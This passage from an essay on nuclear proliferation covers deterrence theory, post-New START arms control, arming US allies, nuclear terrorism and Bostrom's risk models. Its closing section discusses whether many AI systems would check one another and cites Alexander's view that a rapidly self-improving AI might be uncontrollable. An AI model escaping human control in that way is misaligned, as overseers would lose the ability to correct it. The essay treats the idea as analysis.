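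Waltz's reply is persuasive about the culprit but less so about the innocent states, whose caution may not protect them. Under deterrence, states that do not attack are supposed to be safe, but an innocent state that expects retaliation anyway may put its forces on alert or even strike first. Waltz also assumes a deliberate attack, but a missile fired by mistake could cause the same confusion.

Talmadge thinks the uncertainty of a world with several independent nuclear rivals strengthens deterrence, but only a little, because deterrence was already strong. It also gives states more ways to go to war unintentionally, since each has to judge what several others consider vital. In her version of Waltz's slogan, more may be somewhat better "until it is much worse". She relies on theory, some history and imagined scenarios.

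### The United States, Russia and China

The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that China's arsenal has grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. SIPRI's estimates show a slower rise, from 320 in 2020 to 620 in January 2026. Tandon (2026), in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, cites SIPRI's estimate of about 100 new warheads a year since 2023, but the January 2026 figure is only 20 higher than a year earlier, so growth may have slowed.

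According to Albessard, the US Department of Defense expected China to come close to the number of deployed American warheads by 2035 if the United States kept to New START's limits. China would have to add about 86 warheads a year to go from 600 in 2024 to the treaty's limit of 1,550 by 2035.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. SIPRI counts more than 1,700 deployed warheads for each country, partly because the treaty's rules counted each bomber as one warhead. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) describes how the treaty weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, though he promised to respect the limits.

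The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, argued that the United States now faced several nuclear powers. *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (IBC World News, 2026) quotes him as calling a treaty with only one of them "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward". China refused to take part. Tandon quotes its foreign ministry as saying that its forces were on a "totally different scale" from those of the United States and Russia.

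Equal limits are harder for three states to accept than for two. If the United States, Russia and China could each deploy 1,550 warheads, each would face a combined 3,100 from the other two, and China could deploy more than twice as many warheads as it now owns. A higher limit for the United States would give Russia a reason to demand one too, while a lower limit for China would require it to accept permanent inferiority.

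Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a joint statement they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limits, but also that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (2026), thinks China avoided committing itself to a three-way negotiation that it considers unfair.

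Little has followed so far. The next day Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either between Russia and the United States or among all three states, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. On 25 November Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would keep working on the subject, but Life.ru reported that no three-way consultations were planned. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls the summit a missed opportunity. He notes that the three states have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. He wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START.

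The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, so only the American–Chinese one is missing. China gave the United States notice of two missile tests over the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026, without being obliged to. Such notice would help prevent false alarms, which could be more confusing with three rivals, and would not require agreement on how many weapons each may have. A more ambitious step would be for all three to keep to New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept this because it is unlikely to reach 700 even if it loads every launcher, but without inspections the others might not trust it.

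### Whether the United States needs more weapons

Andrew Krepinevich, an American defence analyst, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2022 that three nuclear rivals cannot each match the other two combined, and that this makes their rivalry less stable than the earlier rivalry between two. In 2023 the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan panel appointed by Congress, recommended changing American nuclear forces to deal with "the larger number of targets" that China's growth had created.

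Those targets include China's nuclear weapons. Strategists call attacks on an enemy's forces, including its nuclear weapons, "counterforce". If China built 300 new missile silos, for example, and the United States wanted to aim two warheads at each, it would need 600 more warheads, over a third of the number that New START allowed. The number of warheads the United States needs then rises with China's arsenal, as it does when a state tries to match its rivals.

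Albessard, who opposes a build-up, describes two other arguments for one. The first is that Russia, China and North Korea might act together, or that one of them might attack while the United States was fighting another. The second is that Russia has about 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons, many more than the United States, which might leave an American president with too few options for responding to a limited attack. Narang, who studied smaller nuclear powers as an academic before serving in the Biden administration, wrote in 2024 with his former colleague Pranay Vaddi that Washington would need "more, different, and better" nuclear capabilities.

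Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter replied in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that the existing American arsenal can deter both China and Russia because enough of it would survive to retaliate against both. They argued that the United States needs more warheads in response to more Chinese silos only if it insists on being able to destroy the silos. By the standard of 100 surviving warheads for each rival, only about one in nine of the 1,770 deployed American warheads would have to survive.

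Albessard thinks a larger American force aimed at enemy nuclear weapons would do harm. China or Russia might fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons, or plan to launch on warning. Each might also build more weapons so that enough would survive an attack. He cites Russia's development of a nuclear-armed torpedo that can cross an ocean, and China's pursuit of a force that the United States could not disarm. He thinks doubts about American promises are a bigger problem for allies than any shortage of warheads.

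China's motives are less certain than this suggests. In Sukin and Mukherjee's edited roundtable, Nicola Leveringhaus attributes China's build-up partly to fear of American missile defences and conventional weapons, but also to domestic politics under Xi. If domestic politics is the main cause, American restraint may not slow the build-up much.

American industry would struggle to build more weapons quickly. According to Albessard, the projected cost of the new Sentinel missile has risen 81 per cent above the original estimate, and its first test flight may not come before March 2028. Congress wanted at least 80 new plutonium cores a year by about 2030, but by 2024 the Los Alamos laboratory had produced only one that was certified for use. These production problems are less of an obstacle to putting stored warheads on existing missiles and bombers, because the United States already has about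 1,930 usable warheads in storage. Even supporters of this option, however, say it would take several years.

A second rival might take advantage of a war with the first, and that danger is a better argument for a larger force than matching is. But the United States would probably run short of ships, aircraft and conventional missiles long before it ran short of nuclear warheads. Albessard therefore wants allies to buy more conventional weapons. Trump has sounded closer to Waltz than to the commission. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit he told Fox News, "You only need about ten," but added that he would find it hard to make deep cuts.

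### From the United States to Pakistan

A change in American forces can affect states that have no nuclear rivalry with the United States. Debak Das, another contributor to the roundtable, describes "a cascade effect of reactionary vertical proliferation", in which rivalry between the United States and China leads to new weapons in South Asia:

1. The United States improves its missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, and China fears that it could no longer retaliate.
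2. China builds more nuclear weapons. India, which lost at least twenty soldiers in a border clash with China in 2020, worries about its own ability to retaliate.
3. India adds submarines and longer-range missiles. Pakistan cannot be sure that they are meant only for China.
4. Pakistan improves its own force, which alarms India.

How much an American buildup enlarges Pakistan's arsenal depends on how strongly China, India and Pakistan each respond. If each adds half as many warheads as the state before it, 1,000 new American warheads lead to 500 more in China, 250 in India and 125 in Pakistan, which would increase Pakistan's arsenal by almost three quarters. If each adds only a tenth as many, Pakistan adds one warhead.

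SIPRI's estimates suggest that the response in numbers has been weak so far. Between 2020 and 2026 China's arsenal grew by about 300 warheads, India's by 40 and Pakistan's by 10. The usable American stockpile shrank slightly over the same years, so China was not responding to growth in that stockpile, though it may have been responding to other American weapons, as Das and Leveringhaus suggest.

Changes in the kind of weapon may matter more. India tested a long-range missile with several warheads in March 2024. Such a missile helps India threaten more targets in China, but Pakistan may see it as a way for India to destroy Pakistan's small force in a first strike. The chain may not end in Pakistan. In December 2024 a senior White House official said Pakistan was working on missiles that could eventually reach the United States.

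## Whether allies of the United States should get the bomb

Waltz thought nuclear weapons would make almost any government careful, so his argument did not depend much on who got them. Supporters of selective spread want only certain states to have the bomb, usually because those states are stable or because their enemies already have it. When the chosen states are allies, American writers often call this "friendly proliferation".

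Interest in allies getting their own nuclear weapons has grown because they have come to doubt extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state's promise to retaliate on behalf of an ally. According to *Don't Let American Allies Go Nuclear*, a Federation of American Scientists commentary, allies are again asking whether the United States would risk Boston to protect Berlin. A nuclear-armed Germany would have less trouble than the United States persuading Russia that it would retaliate for an attack on Berlin.

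### Two earlier versions

In their 1982 model, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker assumed that leaders weigh expected gains against expected losses, and that no leader will use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate with its own. Under these assumptions, a quarrel between two states can turn nuclear only if exactly one of them has the bomb, so the chance of nuclear conflict falls to zero once every state has it.

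As more states get the bomb, the number of one-sided pairs, in which only one state has it, rises until half the world's states are armed, then falls to zero when all are. If k of N states have the bomb, there are k(N−k) such pairs. With 193 states, nine nuclear arsenals produce 1,656 one-sided pairs and twelve produce 2,172. Most of these pairs have no quarrel, so it matters which state gets the bomb. Arming South Korea would remove its dangerous one-sided pair with North Korea and add 183 pairs with unarmed states, nearly all of them harmless.

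The model's zero follows from its assumption that nobody attacks a state that can retaliate. The model leaves out false alarms and cases where two governments each expect the other to back down. Even a small risk between each pair of nuclear-armed states would leave a world of such states far from safe.

Mearsheimer argued in Foreign Affairs in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons. About 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads were still on its territory. He expected Russia to threaten Ukraine sooner or later, thought Ukraine's army was too weak to stop it, and doubted that any outside power would promise to fight for Ukraine, so he saw nuclear weapons as the only reliable deterrent. Ukraine instead agreed in 1994 to give up the warheads in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

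Many people have thought more highly of Mearsheimer's argument since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. IPG-Journal's *Hauptsache Abschreckung*, a German commentary, argues that Russia would probably not have risked invading a nuclear-armed Ukraine on that scale. Digi24's *Mitul bombei atomice*, a Romanian summary of a Foreign Affairs analysis, presents the opposing view that recent wars show nuclear deterrence failing. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents used drones hidden in lorries to destroy at least ten Russian bombers, by Ukraine's count, although Moscow had warned that it might respond to an attack on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons.

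The drone attack is poor evidence against Mearsheimer. Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion, so it had much less to lose than a state at peace, and losing some bombers did not threaten Russia's survival. A better objection is that Ukraine had the warheads but could not fire them, because Moscow kept control of the launch codes. IPG-Journal also mentions the problems of command and of keeping the weapons usable. Ukraine would have needed time to solve these problems, while neighboring Russia wanted the warheads back. Like Waltz on Iran, Mearsheimer was more persuasive about a finished deterrent than about how a state would get one.

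### The case for Canada, Germany and Japan

Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond, two professors at the University of Oklahoma, revived the argument in Foreign Affairs in November 2025. Vandenbroeck, in *Selective Proliferation Will Strengthen the Global Order*, reproduces their case, which has six main premises:

1. The United States wants to spend less on defending its allies, and cannot safely leave Europe while Germany has no deterrent of its own.
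2. Nuclear weapons would protect these allies even if the United States withdrew. Japan's threats would also be more believable than American ones, because Japan is closer to China and has more at stake.
3. Canada, Germany and Japan have stable governments, professional armed forces and firm civilian control, so the added risk of an accident is small.
4. Few other states would follow, because states usually build the bomb in response to a neighbouring rival.
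5. All three support the rule against conquest, so arming them would strengthen the states that defend it.
6. The United States could manage the change by giving diplomatic cover and advice on controlling the weapons.

Canada has a weaker case for getting the bomb than Germany or Japan. Graefrath and Raymond acknowledge that neither Russia nor China currently threatens Canadian territory, and the United States would almost certainly respond to an attack on Canada. Germany and Japan are much closer to nuclear-armed adversaries.

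The third premise weakens another part of the argument. Graefrath and Raymond observe that if Kim Jong Un can handle a nuclear arsenal prudently, leaders in Ottawa, Berlin and Tokyo surely can. But if even Kim is careful, there is much less reason to limit the bomb to trustworthy states. Graefrath and Raymond cannot accept that conclusion as easily as Waltz could, because they still want to keep the bomb from adversaries and unreliable governments.

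They also suggest that the three allies consider promising not to use nuclear weapons first, at least while American protection lasts. If Germany kept this promise, it could deter a nuclear attack but not a conventional invasion. It would have to drop the promise or build a much larger army before the United States could leave.

### The years before a force is ready

An ally building its first weapons would also risk preventive attack. Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, thinks this danger would begin to fade only once the ally had perhaps 100 or more weapons that could survive an attack. Before then, adversaries could bomb its facilities, sabotage them or cut off its trade. A democracy's programme would probably also have to survive at least one election in which the opposition promised to cancel it.

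*Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance* (Montgomery and Yoshihara, 2026) examines what China could do to Japan. China has already restricted exports and tourism over a remark by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi about Taiwan. In January 2026 it assembled more than 1,400 fishing boats in a 200-mile line in the East China Sea, and it could send such fleets to the disputed Senkaku Islands. It also has accurate conventional missiles that can reach all of Japan. Montgomery and Yoshihara think China might use these missiles if it believed the American alliance was weakening, which is also when Japan would be most likely to want the bomb.

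The United States could respond in two ways when an ally seeks the bomb. In unmanaged spread, it neither stops the ally nor helps much, and the ally faces the dangers of building an arsenal largely alone. Even after its first bomb, the ally would have a small force facing a much larger one, and it might have cut its conventional forces to pay for the weapons. In managed spread, the United States supplies technology, protects the ally while it builds, and keeps making up for the weaknesses of the ally's arsenal. This is safer, but it requires the United States to take on the burdens that letting allies get the bomb was supposed to remove.

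This dilemma is the best argument against selective spread, but its strength depends on how long the United States has to help. Suppose protecting an ally during its build-up costs an extra 3 units a year for ten years, and the United States then saves 1 unit a year. It would break even 40 years after the start, or after 20 if the extra protection cost only 1 unit a year. Montgomery and Yoshihara expect help to continue after the build-up, in which case the United States might never save anything.

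*The Perils of "Selective Proliferation" for U.S. Allies and the Global Order* (Albessard 2025), a reply published by the Japan Institute of International Affairs, points out that none of the three countries has the satellites and other sensors it would need to find targets for its warheads by itself. If they borrowed American ones, they would still depend on Washington. Japanese officials examined the nuclear option in 1968, 1970 and 1995. Each time they concluded that it would probably make Japan less secure, partly because it might invite a preventive strike and partly because Japan had nowhere suitable to test a weapon.

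Graefrath and Raymond think a nuclear force would help Germany and Canada meet NATO's target of spending 5 per cent of GDP on defence. Dalton quotes NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, who said in January 2026 that Europeans would need to spend 10 per cent to defend themselves without the United States. Rutte was arguing for the alliance and gave no breakdown of the figure, but most nuclear-armed states have kept large conventional forces as well.

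### An ally with its own bomb

William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, objected in 1965 that the United States could neither choose exactly who got the bomb nor stay out of a war serious enough for an ally to use it. Dalton builds on both points. If a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, Japan would still expect American help, and China would still plan for attacks on American bases in Japan. The United States would run much the same risks but have less say over how the war went.

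Supporters reply that a second centre of decision strengthens deterrence. Suppose Russia thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the United States would retaliate for an attack on Germany, and a 60 per cent chance that Germany would. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that at least one would retaliate is 68 per cent. But the extra deterrence depends on that independence, which would also let Germany start a nuclear war that an American president did not want and could not veto.

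Graefrath and Raymond accept that Washington would lose some influence. They see that influence as a way to keep China and Russia from dominating their regions, and think German and Japanese bombs would do so more reliably. The approach works only while the allies want the same things as the United States.

Dalton uses the Suez crisis of 1956 as a warning about lost influence, but it partly supports the other side, because Britain already had the bomb and American economic pressure still forced it to withdraw. France is a better example. It tested a weapon in 1960, and in 1966 it left NATO's military command and told American forces to leave the country. Pakistan is a worse case. The United States overlooked its nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s to get help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and Pakistani technology later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya.

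Even a stable democracy can elect a reckless leader. South Korea is not Graefrath and Raymond's first choice among allies to get nuclear weapons, but they say it would be a safe and reliable owner. South Korean prosecutors have accused former president Yoon Suk-yeol of sending drones over Pyongyang in 2024 to provoke an attack and justify martial law. Dalton thinks such a provocation would have been even more dangerous if South Korea had had nuclear weapons.

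### Who would follow

Graefrath and Raymond expect Britain and France to tolerate a German bomb because they have their own, and think Poland might settle for sharing an ally's weapons. They admit that a Japanese bomb might push South Korea to build one, but think its ties to the United States make this less likely. Albessard finds this unconvincing because the two countries have long mistrusted each other. Graefrath and Raymond's own rule is that neighbouring rivals are the most likely to follow a country that gets the bomb, so South Korea should be among the most likely to follow Japan.

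Three new allied arsenals would bring the number of nuclear-armed states to twelve, and adding Poland and South Korea would bring it to fourteen. Japan alone could add three hostile pairs (with China, North Korea and Russia) to the eight counted earlier.

Jacobin's *The Return of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) argues that Graefrath and Raymond underestimate how willing America's rivals would be to respond by helping their own allies get the bomb. Dalton notes that Russia has already placed nuclear weapons in Belarus, though under Russian control, much as the United States keeps some in Europe. To match what Graefrath and Raymond propose, China or Russia would have to give their allies warheads or the means to make them.

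The Non-Proliferation Treaty is another obstacle. A member may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and Graefrath and Raymond want the three allies to do so openly. But the treaty also forbids the United States from helping any state outside the five recognized nuclear powers to make the bomb, so American technical help to the allies would break the treaty even after they had left. Germany also renounced nuclear weapons in the 1990 treaty that settled its reunification.

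The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived past exceptions, including American acceptance of India's arsenal and Chinese help to Pakistan. Dalton thinks this was probably because those exceptions mostly concerned states outside the treaty. Germany and Japan are among the members it was designed to restrain, so their departure would be a much harder test.

### What American experts report

Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, interviewed 42 American experts between December 2025 and March 2026. They came from 25 organizations, and Chevreuil put the same 20 questions to each. One question concerned the outlook on friendly proliferation in their professional circles:

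| Outlook reported | Experts |
|---|---|
| Negative | 21 |
| Mixed or becoming more positive | 15 |
| Positive | 4 |
| Not discussed | 2 |

These answers describe what the experts think their colleagues believe, and several of them may have been describing the same colleagues. Chevreuil chose the participants for variety and does not claim that they represent the whole profession. Thirty of the 42 specialize in nuclear policy. These specialists were more hostile to the idea than experts on grand strategy or particular regions, so a different mix would have produced different totals.

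The specialists may be more hostile because they understand the dangers better, or because people who already oppose the spread of nuclear weapons tend to enter the field. Interviews cannot separate these explanations. The participants also include Sagan and Dalton, so the study is not fully independent of the published arguments. The study is useful evidence that the idea has become respectable enough to discuss, but expert opinion cannot show whether a Japanese bomb would prevent a war.

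When Chevreuil asked about American policy, thirty participants thought the United States was unlikely to officially support friendly proliferation, while seven thought it might quietly accept an ally's bomb. Donald Trump said in 2016 that Japanese and South Korean nuclear weapons might be inevitable and even useful. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, once wrote that the balance against China should sometimes come before non-proliferation, but in office he has said the United States would "strenuously oppose" the further spread of nuclear weapons.

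### Where the possible newcomers stand

South Korea, Japan, Poland, Germany and Saudi Arabia all belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none had announced a nuclear weapons programme by mid-2026. Some discuss the possibility much more openly than others.

Public support for a national bomb is strongest in South Korea. Montgomery and Yoshihara report that a large majority of the public favours one, though only a minority of the country's strategic elite does. President Yoon raised the possibility in January 2023, then reaffirmed the country's treaty commitments that April in return for a larger role in American nuclear planning. In late 2025 the United States agreed to cooperate with South Korea on nuclear-powered submarines. Fourteen of Chevreuil's experts saw this as a way to ease the pressure for a bomb, while nine feared it would give South Korea a route to the fuel technology needed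 to build one.

Japan still officially follows its three principles of not possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them into the country. Prime Minister Takaichi hinted in November 2025 that she might revisit the wording, and a month later an unnamed adviser reportedly said Japan should have the bomb. In February 2026 she reaffirmed the principles and distanced herself from the idea of sharing American nuclear weapons. Japan has the plutonium, rockets and engineers to build a bomb.

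In March 2025 Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk indicated that he would consider a nuclear arsenal, which War on the Rocks treated as an unsurprising response to Trump's doubts about defending allies. President Karol Nawrocki said in February 2026 that Poland should begin work on nuclear defences. This work could mean sharing an ally's weapons, which would not make Poland an independent nuclear power.

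Germans also debate the bomb, but their government is working on conventional missiles. *Euro-Chauvinism is a Bad Reason For Nuclear War* (Un-Diplomatic, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from November that Germany and Britain are developing missiles that could strike deep inside Russia. A British official said nuclear facilities would not be targets. France wants the plans to fit its nuclear doctrine, because Russia might misread a strike. A German decision could therefore affect whether a war turned nuclear, even without a German bomb.

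Saudi Arabia has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, and its position on getting the bomb depends mainly on Iran. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would do the same as soon as possible. In November 2025 the Saudi and American governments issued a joint declaration on civilian nuclear cooperation. Critics worry that this cooperation could lead to uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia, which would shorten the time needed to make a weapon.

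In February 2026, Canada's defence minister, David McGuinty, also denied any plan to acquire nuclear weapons, after a former military chief had said the country should keep its options open, according to TASS's *Canada’s nuclear weapons development would result in international isolation*.

### What Waltz and Sagan had already argued

Supporters of letting some allies acquire nuclear weapons rely on Waltz's claim that a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. Critics reply that new nuclear states are rarely satisfied with a small arsenal, and that the years spent building one are dangerous. Both sides have made these arguments since the 1980s, and newer cases have not settled the debate.

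If only allies that are stable democracies got the bomb, that would answer part of Sagan's case, since their leaders can overrule the military and independent experts can criticize it. It would not answer all of it, because the American forces whose mistakes he documented had those safeguards too.

Waltz asked whether the spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely. In a newer part of the dispute, Graefrath and Raymond also ask whether it would let the United States do less for its allies. An ally's bomb could make war less likely without letting the United States do less, if it kept the peace only because American forces stayed to protect it.

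## Small groups and AI systems as the additional actors

If Canada, Germany or Japan built a nuclear bomb, its enemies would still know whom to threaten and what it had to lose. That may not be true of terrorist groups, private individuals or AI systems. Several writers have asked how much of the argument about nuclear deterrence still holds when such actors can also do enormous damage.

### Terrorists

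Sagan and Waltz discussed terrorism in the second edition of their book, after the attacks of September 2001, and again in a magazine exchange about nuclear disarmament. In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan complained that Waltz ignored nuclear terrorism because he had "no credible way to address it". Jihadists, left-wing radicals and apocalyptic cults have all tried to get nuclear weapons, and Sagan thinks proliferation would improve their chances, because each new arsenal gives thieves another target and extremists another group of insiders to recruit. In August 2001, two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan.

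Waltz answered that terrorists are weak because, although they can kill thousands of people, they cannot tear a society apart or occupy and govern territory. He thought it a relief to face them instead of strong enemies. This fits badly with the rest of his theory. He held that one or two surviving warheads could restrain a superpower, because no gain is worth losing a city. A group that stole one warhead could also destroy a city, so it would no longer be weak.

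Some groups have no use for a nuclear weapon. FPRI's *Does Nuclear Deterrence Apply in the Age of Terrorism* (2009) separates instrumental terrorists from apocalyptic ones. The Palestinians who hijacked airliners in the 1970s were instrumental. They wanted the world's attention as leverage against governments, and destroying a city would not have helped. No instrumental group made much effort to get a nuclear weapon. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, wanted to kill as many people as possible. Its leaders might still have preferred to stay alive, but they had no capital city for an enemy to threaten.

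### Tracing an attack to its sponsor

Terrorists cannot easily make plutonium or enriched uranium, so a group that wanted a bomb would probably need a state's weapon or material. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that no government would hand over a weapon, because the victim would find out who had supplied it. They found that investigators had identified the groups behind 97 per cent of past terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major American ally. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* gives a rate of 73 per cent for high-casualty attacks in general.

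Once the group is known, its sponsor should be easy to identify. Few countries sponsor terrorism, and few groups have more than one sponsor. In 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. The victim might also retaliate without waiting for proof. *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, gives the example of a nuclear attack on Israel by Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran supports. Lieber and Press doubt that lingering uncertainty about Iran's role would stop Israel from retaliating.

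These rates are high enough to deter almost any government. A sponsor expects to gain G if nobody identifies it and to lose L if somebody does. At a 73 per cent chance of exposure, it should go ahead only if G is more than 2.7 times L, and at 97 per cent only if G is more than 32 times L. No plausible gain is 2.7 times as large as the loss of a country. For a group with nothing to lose, L is close to zero, so even certain exposure does little to deter it.

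The number of possible sponsors can also grow. By June 2025, Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium meant that Pakistan was no longer the only possible sponsor with enough material. A group could also steal a bomb or material without a sponsor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) accepts, as its title suggests, only that a handoff by a state may be unlikely. A government that fears retaliation for a bomb stolen from its stores has a strong reason to guard them, but Sagan and Waltz disagree about whether that reason is enough.

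### If nuclear weapons were easy to make

Terrorists have never had a nuclear weapon, as far as anyone knows, largely because the material for one is so hard to produce. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagines in his 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In his thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

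Secrecy would not last, because other physicists would find the same trick. Governments could try to ban glass, metal or batteries, but people would have hidden some. Eventually extortionists, people seeking revenge and people acting out of curiosity would destroy many cities. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would help destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. Deterrence cannot stop them, even if the police are certain to catch every one.

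The number of actors matters enormously here. Suppose that one actor in 10,000 is beyond deterrence, and that the actors who get the weapon are a random sample. The formula used earlier for accidents gives the chance that at least one of them is of this kind:

| Actors with the weapon | Chance that at least one cannot be deterred |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
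| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Even if Waltz is right about nine nuclear-armed states, or eighteen, his argument would not support any conclusion about 10,000 small groups. Bostrom makes the same point. He would not be very alarmed if a handful of states could launch a nuclear first strike and only one in a million actors with that ability would choose to. But he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

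He worries about the incentives states face. He imagines a world where submarines are easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so that whoever strikes first survives almost unharmed. Ordinary leaders might then attack out of fear. This agrees with Waltz's condition that part of each force must survive a first strike, and it means that the same few governments could be safe with one technology and very dangerous with another.

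The table assumes that owners are a random sample, but states choose whether to build nuclear weapons, and Narang and Sagan think personal dictators are especially keen to have them. The difficulty of making a weapon also rules out many people. If five semi-skilled people could make a bomb in a year, but its yield was only a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, civilization would probably last only a few years, since one success would be enough to end it.

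Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the apocalyptic residual to change their minds would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He is unsure whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people, everyone alive or some number in between, a range of about four powers of ten. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is just as uncertain. Halving the residual reduces the number of potential attackers by only 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 7.5 per cent of that range, which is consistent with his estimate.

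Bostrom's remedy is policing so thorough that nobody could prepare such an attack unnoticed. In one version, everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones that software monitors all day. He does not recommend building this now, and he leaves open whether any technology that would make mass destruction so easy exists. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm with guns, poisons, germs, aircraft or computers. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims the world is already moving towards easy mass destruction, but it is less effective against Bostrom's thought experiment, in which the danger arrives with a single discovery.

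### When nobody means any harm

More actors can bring disaster even if all of them are well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider an action that any one of N agents can take alone and that affects everybody. Each agent wants to act only if the action would do good on balance, but each can misjudge it. If the true value V is negative, the action goes ahead whenever at least one agent makes a large enough mistake:

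p = 1 − F(−V)

P = 1 − (1−p)^N

Here F gives the distribution of the agents' errors, p is the chance that one agent wrongly thinks the action worthwhile, and P is the chance that at least one does. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 per cent:

| Agents able to act alone | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
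| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 9 | 79% |
| 18 | 96% |

Here, the number of agents matters at a much smaller group size than in Bostrom's case of people bent on destruction. Four careful, public-spirited agents have an even chance of doing something they would all regret.

One of their historical examples concerns the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism themselves and published it. They knew this might help India, Pakistan and South Africa, but thought the benefits outweighed that risk.

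An agent who understands the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by demanding better evidence before acting. In one version of the model, where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, an agent should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54 when one other agent could also act, and above 1 when three others could. Agents can also vote or let one of them decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the bias, because the group then makes no more mistakes than one person would.

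History gives some reason to doubt that more conformity would be better. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that a bias towards it did some good. Neither explanation gives much reassurance about actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing the design of a weapon.

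### Many AI systems checking one another

Sam Altman and Elon Musk argued the opposite, that more actors would be safer, when they launched the AI company OpenAI in December 2015. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether their plan to give its work away would help a villain. Altman answered that humanity restrains its bad members because most people are good, and that "many, many AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI far stronger than all the others would be much more dangerous, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

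Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open* (2015), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, replies with a parable about nuclear weapons. In the 1920s, some public-spirited people fear that one country will get the atomic bomb first and rule the world. So they invent a bomb that anyone can make from Model T car parts and send the instructions to every household. But a small mistake in building the bomb blows up half the planet, and within a week both hemispheres are gone.

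Alexander's case depends on two premises about AI. The first is that AI might improve from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in about a month, leaving no time for rival systems to balance one another. The second is that nobody may be able to control such a system, so it would hardly matter whether its owner was good or evil. Under those conditions, much as in the unilateralist's curse, publishing AI research lets the most careless person in the world set the pace, because a developer who skips years of safety tests will always finish before one who does not.

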